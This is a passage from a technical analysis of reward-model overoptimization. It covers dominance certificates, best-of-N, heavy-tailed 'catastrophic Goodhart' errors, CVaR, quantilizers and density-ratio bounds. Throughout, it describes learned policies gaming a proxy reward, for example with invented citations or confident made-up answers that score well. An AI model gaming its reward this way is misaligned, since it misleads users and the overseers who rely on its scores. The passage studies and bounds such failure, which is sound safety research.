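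C3 can fail on data pooled across prompts even if the method reweights responses by score alone on each prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reference policy gives two equally likely responses to each. On the first prompt, one response has a proxy reward of 1 and a true outcome of 0, and the other has a proxy reward of 2 and a true outcome of 1. On the second, one response has a proxy reward and true outcome of 2, and the other has a proxy reward and true outcome of 3. Across both prompts, half of the reference policy's responses with a proxy reward of 2 have a true outcome of 1. Under best-of-2, that share rises to three quarters, because 2 is the higher score on the first prompt and the lower score on the second. C3 therefore fails on the pooled data, but best-of-2 dominates the reference policy on V on each prompt, and hence over both together. The conditions are sufficient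 but not necessary, so a violation in pooled data does not by itself mean that outcomes got worse.

### New responses with the same score

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, so it may treat responses with equal scores differently. If D's true outcome in the four-response example were 4, the reward model would be correct about every response the reference policy gives, and C1 would then hold. Training could still find a fifth response, E, that the reference policy never gives. E might read as well as D and get the same proxy reward of 4, but rely on an invented citation and have a true outcome of 0.

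A learned policy that returns only D and E always scores 4, so it dominates on U. At a score of 4, the reference policy's true outcome is always 4, but the learned policy's is 0 whenever it returns E, so C3 fails. The reference policy never has a true outcome of 0, so any share of E rules out dominance on V, and a share above 37.5% brings the learned policy's mean true outcome below the reference policy's 2.5. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's responses could not have found this problem, because the reward model makes no errors on them.

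C3 can also fail without a new response. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analysed, when a common response and a rare one have the same above-average proxy reward, the logit of the common one rises faster. If the common response has the worse true outcome, training shifts the mix of responses at that score toward it.

C3 as stated does not apply when a new response scores higher than every reference response, because there are no reference responses at that score to compare with. The proof still works if, for each v, some non-decreasing curve g(u) lies at or below the learned policy's $G_\pi(v \mid u)$ at every score the learned policy reaches, and at or above $G_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid u)$ at every score the reference policy reaches. If E scored 5, no such curve would exist for v = 1, because it would have to be 1 at scores up to 4 and then fall to 0 at a score of 5.

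### A proxy that is an increasing function of the true outcome

In one simple case C1 and C3 hold for every policy. Suppose U = h(V) for a strictly increasing function h. A response then has a true outcome of at least v exactly when its proxy reward is at least h(v), so

$$\Pr_\pi[V \ge v] = \Pr_\pi[U \ge h(v)] \ge \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[U \ge h(v)] = \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[V \ge v].$$

Dominance on U is then equivalent to dominance on V. The ordering of means can still differ between U and V, because h can widen some gaps between values and narrow others, as in the earlier comparison of a middle response with an even mix of a better and a worse one.

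The function h must be strictly increasing. If h is flat over some range, the reward model gives the same score to better and worse responses within it, and a policy can shift from the better ones to the worse ones without changing U.

The function relating V to U must also be the same on every prompt, which preference data cannot ensure. In the two-prompt example from the discussion of pooling, let V equal U on the first prompt and U + 10 on the second. The reward model then orders responses perfectly within each prompt, but the pooled certificate still does not transfer to U.

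### A proxy that is never wrong by more than e

Suppose instead that U and V are on the same scale and never differ by more than e on any response. Write $Q^U_\pi(q)$ for the learned policy's quantile of U at rank q, and similarly for the others. Since V is never below U − e, each quantile of V is at least the corresponding quantile of U minus e. The same holds with U and V exchanged. Therefore

$$Q^V_\pi(q) \ge Q^U_\pi(q) - e \ge Q^U_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - e \ge Q^V_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - 2e.$$

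If the learned policy dominates the reference policy on the proxy reward, and the reward model's error is at most e on every response, then each quantile of the learned policy's true outcome is at most 2e below the reference policy's. The loss is exactly 2e if the reference policy always gives a response that the reward model underrates by e, and the learned policy always gives one with the same score that the reward model overrates by e.

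If the learned policy beats the reference policy by a margin m at some quantile of U, the same steps give a loss of at most 2e − m there, so a margin above 2e guarantees an improvement. Hsiao and colleagues describe a related tool from medicine, the surrogate threshold effect of Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a meaningful effect on the outcome, or a non-negative effect if the aim is only to avoid the paradox. Statisticians estimate this threshold from several past trials, whereas 2e is a worst-case bound.

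The bound is vacuous at rank q when $Q^V_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - 2e$ is no higher than the lowest possible true outcome. It is vacuous at every rank when 2e is at least the range of V, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means an e of 0.5 or more. With an e of 0.1 and a reference median of 0.6, the bound allows a median as low as 0.4.

If a reward model scores response b at least as high as response a, although a is truly better, then 2e is at least the true gap between them, because V(a) ≤ U(a) + e ≤ U(b) + e ≤ V(b) + 2e. Rescaling the reward with an increasing transformation does not help, since the two responses stay in the wrong order. In the four-response example, D outscores C although its true outcome is lower by 3. That is the full range of V, so 2e is at least 3 and the bound is vacuous. In Gans's example, the faulty response outscores the good one, and the true gap is 0.5. The bound therefore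 allows the top quantiles to fall from 0.9 to 0.4, the faulty response's true outcome, even though U and V have a correlation of 0.88 on the reference policy.

A single bad misjudgement anywhere among the possible responses therefore ruins the bound. A more realistic assumption is that the error stays within e except on a share δ of each policy's responses. Each of the two steps between U and V then costs δ in rank as well as e in value:

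$$Q^V_\pi(q) \ge Q^V_{\mathrm{ref}}(q - 2\delta) - 2e \quad \text{for } q > 2\delta.$$

If δ is 1%, the learned policy's median true reward is at most 2e below the reference policy's 48th percentile, and the bound doesn't cover the learned policy's worst 2% of responses.

The share δ has to hold for both policies, but optimization can make it very different between them. Rescaling Gans's proxy to equal V on the good and fair responses makes it exactly right on 98% of the reference policy's responses. After tilting at β = 0.005, the same proxy is badly wrong on 69% of the tilted policy's responses.

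### Checking the conditions on the learned policy's own outputs

For best-of-N, a developer can feasibly check C1 because it concerns only the reference policy's responses. A reward model can score 20,000 responses to a prompt, and human raters then need to judge only a sample, weighted towards the 200 in the top 1%. Repeating this for every prompt would be too expensive, so the developer would pool prompts and accept that the mix of prompts at a given score may change.

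C3 is harder to check because someone has to rate the true outcomes of the learned policy's responses. Anyone who has those ratings can compare the two policies on V without the proxy. That comparison also needs fewer ratings than C3, which requires a separate comparison at each score.

The same difficulty arises in medicine. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that investigators can test because, unlike earlier ones, they involve only observed data. But Hsiao and colleagues point out that testing such conditions requires a study that measured the outcome. To apply the result to a new study without outcome data, investigators must assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same there. Hsiao and Parast call it "arguably, irrelevant" whether the conditions held in the study that validated the surrogate,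 since investigators can already see whether the paradox occurred in that study.

Their alternative is to estimate the probability of the paradox in the new study. They use several completed trials to fit average curves of outcome against surrogate for the treated and control groups. Each trial's curve may depart from the average by a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. They estimate the size of these departures from the differences between trials. They then simulate the new trial's outcomes many times, for instance 500, from its measured surrogate values, and count the share of simulations in which the treatment does harm. Hsiao and colleagues had earlier done this with one completed trial, but users had to choose the size of the departures themselves.

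A developer could copy this method by treating earlier training runs, with human ratings of their outputs, as the completed trials. The estimate would be reliable only if the new run's curve varies around the average in the same random way as the earlier runs' curves. That is doubtful when each run searches for responses with high proxy rewards. A longer run, or one with a smaller penalty for moving away from the reference policy, may find a type of overrated response that no earlier run produced. The fitted curves would not account for it, so the estimated risk would be too low.

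## What demanding improvement in every quantile does to the tails

At each quantile, dominance sets a minimum proxy reward but no maximum. In the upper tail, a policy can therefore produce a few responses with enormous proxy rewards and still satisfy dominance. In the lower tail, the requirement can force the policy to change, because its worst-scoring responses must score at least as well as the reference policy's. Reward-model errors can do damage in both tails, but in different ways.

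### A large gain from a few responses

Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward follows a Pareto distribution, a standard example of a heavy tail, with Pr(U > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1. Its mean is 2, and one response in a million scores above 1,000. Now raise the total probability of the responses above 1,000 to 1%, keep their relative probabilities the same, and scale everything else down to make room. Responses above 1,000 average 2,000, so they add about 20 to the mean. The KL divergence is

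$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

The same gain is available for much less from responses further out in the tail:

| Threshold | Share above it, reference policy | Share above it, learned policy | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | about 22 | about 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 0.001% | about 22 | about 0.00015 |

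Both learned policies dominate the reference policy on U. The density ratio takes only two values, slightly below 1 under the threshold and very large above it. It therefore never falls as U rises, which is enough for dominance. With the threshold at 1,000, the median proxy reward rises only from 1.414 to 1.421. Almost all of the gain comes from the top 1% of responses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this works for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Their Theorem 1 takes a reference distribution, a target mean and a KL budget, however small, and constructs a distribution that reaches the target within the budget. The construction raises the probability above a threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain, and has three steps:

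1. The probability moved to scores above t is c/t minus the small amount already there. Each unit of it gains more than t, so the mean rises by about c or more.
2. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p), where p is the reference probability of exceeding t.
3. For a heavy tail, p eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every positive a, however small. So ln(1/p) is eventually less than at, and the KL divergence is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence falls to zero as t grows.

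The distribution constructed in their proof satisfies dominance, though they don't mention it. Dominance requires only that c/t be at least p, which holds for large enough t when the mean is finite. So a developer who required both a small KL divergence and a dominance certificate would still accept this policy.

Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL bound does. For example, 1 plus an exponential variable of mean 1 has the same mean as the Pareto proxy, 2. Raising that mean to 22 requires a KL divergence of at least 17 nats, and a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise it only to about 2.017.

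Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, using the facts that adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each finished response by one of two constants, depending on whether its score is above or below t, and then derive the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution. Like best-of-N, this method reweights responses by score alone, so on each prompt only condition C1 can fail.

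### What happens to the true outcome

The learned policies in the table differ from the reference policy on at most 1% of their probability, so if V lies between 0 and 1, its mean can change by at most 0.01. This is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward rises without limit while the mean true outcome ends up no higher than it started. Their corollary states this for a light-tailed V and a heavy-tailed U, as the KL divergence goes to zero.

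The effect is worse for rare failures. If every response that scores above 1,000 is harmful, the first learned policy raises the rate of harm from one in a million to one in a hundred. These responses contribute only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, because the logarithm of a 10,000-fold increase is 9.2 and is weighted by their 1% probability. Some other divergences penalize the increase much more heavily.

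The heavy tail also affects ordinary KL-penalized training. The exact optimum reweights each response by $e^{U/\beta}$, and for the Pareto proxy those weights add up to infinity at every β. The objective then has no maximum, because some policy always does better while adding almost no KL. A real reward model gives finite scores to a finite set of possible texts, so an optimum exists, but it may concentrate on the responses with the most extreme scores.

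Three further theorems describe when true outcomes do improve. All three assume that U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Theorem 4 shows that if V and X are light-tailed and V is unbounded, the mean true outcome at the KL-penalized optimum rises without limit as β falls to zero. Because V and X are independent and $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into a factor for V and a factor for X, training shifts V exactly as it would if there were no error.

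The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. If X and V are independent exponential variables with means 2 and 1, both are light-tailed, but the optimum exists only for β above 2, where the mean of V stays below 2. The argument needs tails that fall faster than every exponential.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler optimization that keeps only the responses with U of at least t, which also always produces dominance on U. Theorem 5 assumes that the error X satisfies a slightly stronger heavy-tail condition and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. As t grows, the mean of V then returns to its value under the reference policy, because a very high score almost always results from one very large error on an ordinary response. If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential, Theorem 6 shows that the mean of an unbounded V rises without limit as t grows.

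Light-tailed errors can stop the true outcome V from improving if they are not independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is a standard normal variable and the error is light-tailed with mean zero at every level of V. Its standard deviation is 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They report that the mean of V among very high-scoring responses tends to 0. The limit is 1, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. With either limit, the mean of V stops improving, whereas independent errors of the same kind would have let it rise without limit.

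### What a very high score reveals

Gui and colleagues work with a bounded true outcome, which suits a grade or a correctness check better. If Q(u) is the height of the calibration curve at rank u, the mean true outcome under best-of-N is

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

One more draw changes this by

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the best of the first N draws is below rank u and the new draw is above it. When the new draw wins, the gain is the rise in the calibration curve from the old winner's rank to the new one's, or a loss if the curve falls. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so with 99 draws, a bend in the curve matters most at the 99th percentile.

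The top of the curve depends on the tail of the error. Take a true outcome that is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let p be the density of an independent error. A correct response needs an error of s − 1 to reach score s, and an incorrect one needs an error of s. The log-odds that a response with score s is correct are therefore

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{incorrect} \mid s)} = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)},$$

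where μ is the share of correct responses under the reference policy. The last term is the evidence that the score provides. For Gaussian errors it grows without limit as s rises. For a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, with scale b, it settles at 1/b. For heavy-tailed errors it shrinks to zero, because an error of 1,000 is hardly less likely than an error of 999. If half of the reference policy's responses are correct, the limits are as follows:

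| Error | Evidence from a very high score | Share correct among the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Grows without limit | 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Student's t (heavy-tailed) | Falls to 0 | 50% |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for incorrect responses | Falls without limit | 0% |

With Student's t errors on 3 degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy is highest at 11 draws. Their approximation gives about 66% at 100 draws, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. Proxy dominance holds at all these values of N, by a margin that grows with N.

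The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent of the true outcome. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on the true outcome, as in their simulations described earlier, best-of-N converges to the outcome with the largest spread. In the log-likelihood of a score s, the s² term depends only on the spread, and the true outcome itself first appears in the s term. The s² term dominates when s is large, so the outcome with the largest spread becomes the most likely. This is also why best-of-N eventually selects incorrect responses in the Gaussian case that Yano and colleagues analysed.

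A test at moderate N can't rule out a later decline. Suppose 0.1% of responses receive a heavy-tailed error and the rest a Gaussian one. With 10 draws, the result differs from the all-Gaussian case by at most 1% of the range of V. As N grows, however, the heavy-tailed errors produce almost all of the highest scores, and the mean true outcome returns to the reference policy's. Gui and colleagues generalize this to show that measuring the curve up to any fixed N can't exclude a later decline. On real reward models, they found top-rank failures only in code generation.

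### Measured tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

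Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also used a method for generating adversarial prompts to search for texts that Starling would score highly. The best texts were so improbable under Llama that a policy returning one of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. Nothing in these results resembles the Pareto example. But the sampling and search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

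Two further experiments used deliberately heavy-tailed errors. In best-of-N simulations with up to 65,536 draws, the true outcome improved steadily when the error was normal. When the error followed a Student's t or lognormal distribution, the true outcome rose at first, then usually began to fall somewhere between around 100 and 1,000 draws. The second experiment trained Pythia 1B with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and added to the reward a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.5. The model went from readable text with a few extra uses of "the" to text consisting largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. According to the paper, clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

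Even with unlimited rewards, a low-KL policy of this kind is one of many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, so true outcomes could still improve. They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on the divergence, because making hacked responses more extreme adds no divergence, while improving ordinary responses does. Using the allowed divergence for hacking therefore raises the reward more than using it to improve ordinary responses.

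*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that tail estimates can depend on the score's scale and the number of prompts. Zhou ran four open models on 30,000 prompts each, scored their completions with a toxicity classifier that returns a probability, and estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. On the raw probabilities, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2, a very heavy tail, but these estimates came from scores piling up near the maximum of 1, and the fitted curve matched the data poorly for three of the four models. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the fit was good and the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

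Zhou measured a toxicity classifier, so his result gives little direct evidence about the error of reward models. Tail estimates for reward models have similar difficulties. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen estimate the shape of the tail for each prompt from how far each score falls below the maximum of 1. The estimate is noisy if they include too few of the top responses, but including too many brings in responses from the middle of the distribution.

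The change of scale in Zhou's study also shows that a heavy-tailed proxy and a bad ranking are separate problems. A dominance certificate and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores, so no increasing transformation of U affects them. Such a transformation can change whether U has a heavy tail. For example, the logarithm of the Pareto proxy has an exponential tail, and KL-penalized training on it has an optimum for any β above 0.5. Rescaling or clipping the reward can therefore remove the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe but leave a harmful response at the top of the ranking.

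Light-tailed errors do not guarantee protection against overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues point out that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it in 2023, although independent, light-tailed errors should prevent it. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors depend on the true outcome, as in the last row of the table above.

### Raising the worst scores

A policy can dominate the reference policy without improving its worst responses, since the definition allows them to stay unchanged. The worst responses must improve if a developer requires a gain in every quantile, for instance a margin above 2e to allow for a reward model that may be wrong by e, or if training has lowered some of the worst scores, which must then rise again for the policy to pass.

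Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, with a proxy reward and a true outcome of 5. In the remaining 10% it gives a clumsy refusal with a proxy reward of 0 and a true outcome of 3. A developer requires every quantile of U to rise by at least 1. Two learned policies both improve the ordinary answers to 6 on both scores. One of them replaces the refusals with clear explanations of what it cannot help with, and the other with confident invented answers:

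| | Proxy reward, 90% and 10% | True outcome, 90% and 10% | Mean true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 3 | 4.8 |
| Clear explanations | 6 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 5.8 |
| Invented answers | 6 and 2 | 6 and 0 | 5.4 |

The two learned policies have identical proxy distributions, so they receive the same certificate with the same margin. The policy that invents answers has a higher mean true outcome than the reference policy, but its worst 10% of outcomes are much worse. If only the mean had to improve, the policy could have improved its ordinary answers and left the refusals unchanged.

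Since the proxy rewards are equal, a KL penalty favours whichever replacement the reference policy was already more likely to give. This can help the developer, because on many prompts the way to raise a low score with the smallest KL penalty is to move probability to an ordinary response that annotators have seen many times. It fails on prompts where every response of the reference policy scores badly, because the policy has to produce something new and the reward model has little data for scoring it. If annotators compare 10,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy, only about 200 of the 20,000 responses come from the worst 1%, and none may resemble the replacement.

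Pooling prompts adds another source of error, because the lowest scores in a pooled distribution may come from prompts whose arbitrary constant happens to be low, and the responses to those prompts can be good. Requiring improvement at the lowest ranks then directs training at these responses, and any change is as likely to exploit the reward model as to improve them.

### How CVaR magnifies scoring errors

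Training methods that protect the lower tail often use CVaR over some worst share a of outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write it in a form that shows what happens to scoring errors:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(U) = \min_{q} \; E[qU] \quad \text{with } 0 \le q \le \tfrac{1}{a} \text{ and } E[q] = 1.$$

q assigns a weight to each response, and the weights must average 1. The minimum puts the largest allowed weight, 1/a, on the worst responses and 0 on the rest. At a = 5%, each response in the tail counts 20 times as much as it does in the mean.

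Suppose 1% of responses are harmful with a true outcome of 0, another 4% are poor with a true outcome of 2, and the rest have a true outcome of 5. The mean is 4.83 and the CVaR at 5% is 1.6. If the reward model overrates the harmful responses by 1, the mean of U is 4.84 and its CVaR is 1.8, so the mistake raises the mean by 0.01 and the CVaR by 0.2. If the error on every response is at most e, the CVaR still changes by at most e. Errors are larger in the CVaR than in the mean when they are concentrated on a few tail responses, and these errors are the least likely to show up in an average accuracy score.

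The weights also determine which scoring errors affect training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy gradient for a CVaR objective. For a response below the tail threshold, an error of e in its score changes the size of its update by e/a. For a response above the threshold, an error has no effect on its update unless it moves the response below the threshold. So if the reward model overrates a harmful response enough to lift it out of the tail, the extra weight goes to other responses and training does not specifically discourage the harmful one. If the reward model underrates a good response enough to put it in the tail, training pushes the policy away from it with up to 20 times the usual weight.

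Ni and Lai study how this affects learning when an adversary flips some of the human comparisons. In their setting, the policy learns from one comparison per episode, and the reward is a linear function of d known features. The main terms in their upper bound on the total loss over K episodes, compared with an optimal policy, are

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{a}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa a},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where C is the number of flipped comparisons and κ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. Going from the ordinary mean (a = 1) to the worst 5% multiplies the first term, which comes from ordinary noise, by about 4.5. It multiplies the second, which comes from the false labels, by 20. These are upper limits on the loss, so actual losses may grow more slowly.

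Dominance implies an improvement in CVaR at every level a, including levels close to zero, where the factor 1/a in CVaR grows without bound. An evaluator who samples 10,000 responses from each policy has only 10 in the worst 0.1%, so a few scoring errors can determine the comparison at that level.

### When the proxy detects the harm

The case for quantile requirements depends on harm that the proxy measures. Liu, Wu and colleagues, like Chittepu and colleagues, object that limits on average harm still allow rare, severe failures.

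Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 10 on 1% of responses and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.09. Training produces policy A, with a cost of 10 on 3% of responses and 0.7 on the rest. Its average cost is 0.98, so it meets any limit on average cost that the reference policy meets, although it triples the rate of severe responses. Policy A fails the dominance test because the chance of a cost of 10 or more has risen from 1% to 3%. If the cost model correctly identifies severe responses, rejecting A prevents real harm, even if the model's scores for mild responses are poor.

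The protection weakens gradually as detection gets worse. If the cost model recognizes 80% of severe responses under both policies, and detected severe responses make up 1% of the reference policy's output, then its total rate of severe responses is 1.25%, and dominance keeps the learned policy at or below that rate. If training shifts the learned policy towards harm that is harder to recognize, and detection falls to 40% for that policy, the same certificate allows a rate of up to 2.5%.

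A policy that dominates the reference policy also has at least as good a mean, so every policy that the dominance requirement admits would also pass a requirement to match the reference policy's mean. The worst policy admitted under dominance therefore can't be worse than the worst one admitted under the mean requirement. But training under dominance can still choose a worse policy. Suppose policy B has a cost of 10 on 1% of responses and 0.7 on the other 99%, but 5 of those 99 percentage points are severe responses that the cost model misses. B's true rate of severe responses is then 6%. If A is slightly more helpful than B, training under the mean requirement picks A, which has a rate of 3%. Dominance excludes A, so training picks B.

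The disagreement between the two sides therefore depends on what the policy does instead when the requirement rules out the harm that the proxy detects. Dominance protects people if the easiest alternative is a safe response, but it can lead to worse outcomes than a limit on the mean would if the easiest alternative is harm that the reward model does not detect.

None of the experiments described here shows which of these is more common. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Gui and colleagues imposed quantile constraints. Ni and Lai compared two versions of a CVaR algorithm under four kinds of attack on the labels, and found lower losses when the algorithm gave less weight to uncertain comparisons. Liu, Wu and colleagues compared a single policy covering many risk levels with separate policies trained for each level. A direct test would train two policies from the same reference model on the same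 reward model, one with a quantile constraint and one with a mean constraint, and match them on KL divergence. People would then have to rate a random sample of each policy's responses as well as its lowest-scoring ones, because the harm that matters most here is harm that has moved out of the proxy's lower tail.

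## Guarantees that hold however wrong the proxy is

Limiting how much more likely training can make any response protects true outcomes without any assumption about the reward model. Collecting new human judgements of the learned policy's own responses does too. A dominance certificate neither limits these increases in likelihood nor includes such judgements.

### Capping the density ratio

Suppose no response is more than k times likelier under the learned policy than under the reference policy, and let H be any set of harmful responses. For each prompt,

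$$\Pr_\pi[H] = \sum_{y \in H} \pi(y \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in H} k\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = k \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[H].$$

Averaging over prompts preserves the inequality. H can be any set, so the developer does not need to know which responses are harmful. The proof also does not use U. If the reference policy causes some harm in 1 response out of 10,000 and k is 10, the learned policy causes it in at most 1 out of 1,000.

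For best-of-N, the cap is k = N. Best-of-N can return a harmful response only if at least one of the N draws is harmful, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single draw. This holds even if the reward model scores responses at random. In Gans's example, where the faulty response has the highest proxy reward, best-of-4 returns it 7.8% of the time, just under the cap of 4 × 2% = 8%. In the four-response example, the cap for best-of-8 is 8 × 25% = 200%, so it rules nothing out. The cap is useful only for harms that the reference policy causes much less often than 1 time in k.

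Dominance does not imply such a cap. The two policies built with Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail construction both dominate the reference policy on U, but one makes the extreme responses 10,000 times more likely and the other 10 million times. Conversely, a sampler that returns the lowest-scoring of N draws fails the dominance test, yet its cap is also N.

The cap does give a weakened form of dominance on V. Taking H to be all responses with a true outcome of t or lower gives

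$$F^V_\pi(t) \le k\,F^V_{\mathrm{ref}}(t) \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad Q^V_\pi(q) \ge Q^V_{\mathrm{ref}}(q/k).$$

With k = 10, the learned policy's median true outcome is at least the reference policy's 5th percentile. Setting k = 1 would give ordinary dominance, but only the reference policy itself has a density ratio of at most 1 everywhere. This agrees with the earlier proof that every change of policy is harmful for some V.

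The cap also bounds the mean from below. In the formula for CVaR, the weights average 1 and never exceed 1/a, and the same is true of the density ratios of a policy with a cap of 1/a. With a cap of k, the learned policy's mean true outcome is therefore at least the reference policy's average over its worst 1/k of responses. In the earlier example with a mean of 4.83 and a CVaR of 1.6 at 5%, a cap of 20 guarantees a mean of at least 1.6.

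### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule called a quantilizer, which has an exact cap. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions of some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. For a language model, a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward. Each of those responses becomes 1/q times as likely as before and the rest get zero probability, so the cap is k = 1/q.

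If a harm has probability 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that probability to at most 1 in 1,000. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 1 nat could raise it to about 15%, even though that budget is smaller than the quantilizer's own KL divergence from the reference policy, which is 2.3 nats.

MIRI reports that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected cost. No policy with a cap of k can return responses from the top share s of the ranking more than ks of the time, and the quantilizer reaches that maximum for every s up to 1/k. It therefore dominates, on U, every other policy with the same cap. For example, best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer both have a cap of 10, but the average rank of a response is 0.91 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for the quantilizer.

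A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 responses and returning one of the ten highest-scoring at random. The cap is still exactly 10, because each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned.

The cap has to apply to the whole course of action that causes the harm. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harm requires five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately can raise each probability to 10%, raising the chance of all five from one in ten billion to one in 100,000.

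Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap, but a developer can test for one. If a share δ of the learned policy's responses have a density ratio above k, then

$$\Pr_\pi[H] \le k \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[H] + \delta.$$

Estimating δ doesn't require judging any responses, because both language models assign an exact probability to each text. If none of 30,000 sampled responses exceeds the ratio, δ is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But long responses can fail this test for harmless reasons. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely.

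### The chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the learned policy's own responses, minus 1. It penalizes large ratios much more heavily than KL does. The two heavy-tailed policies had KL divergences below 0.1 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to bound the true outcome from below. Let r be the correlation between U and V on the reference policy's responses, and let σ be each score's standard deviation there. If r is positive and the learned policy gives only responses that the reference policy can give, then

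$$\frac{E_\pi[V]-E_{\mathrm{ref}}[V]}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{E_\pi[U]-E_{\mathrm{ref}}[U]}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This holds because, when both scores are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the proxy is r times the true outcome plus an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most the square-root term. The rest of the gain in U must come from V.

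In Gans's example r is 0.88, and the bound is close to the actual change in the mean true outcome:

| β | Chi-squared divergence | Lowest change the bound allows | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | +0.056 | +0.081 |
| 0.02 | 1.15 | +0.086 | +0.107 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | +0.039 | +0.041 |
| 0.005 | 23.0 | −0.201 | −0.188 |

This bound limits the loss in true reward and can guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that maximizing its right-hand side gives a policy whose true mean reward is no lower than the reference policy's, because the reference policy scores zero on that side. But they add that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

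The bound depends on r, which a developer has to estimate from judged responses. If the developer judges 50 of the reference policy's responses in Gans's example, there is a 36% chance that none is faulty. The estimate of r would then be exactly 1, because the good and fair responses alone are perfectly correlated. The estimated penalty would be zero, and the formula would give a gain at every β. A version without r holds for any proxy, but it guarantees only that the mean true outcome falls by at most $\sigma_V\sqrt{\chi^2}$, not that it rises.

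Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in five environments. In a glucose-monitoring simulation, the true reward measured patients' health and the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the reference policy's −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on each separate action gave −74.8 thousand, still slightly worse than the reference policy, because small reductions in insulin add up to dangerous glucose levels. Applying the penalty to how often the policy reached each combination of state and action raised the true reward to −47.6 thousand.

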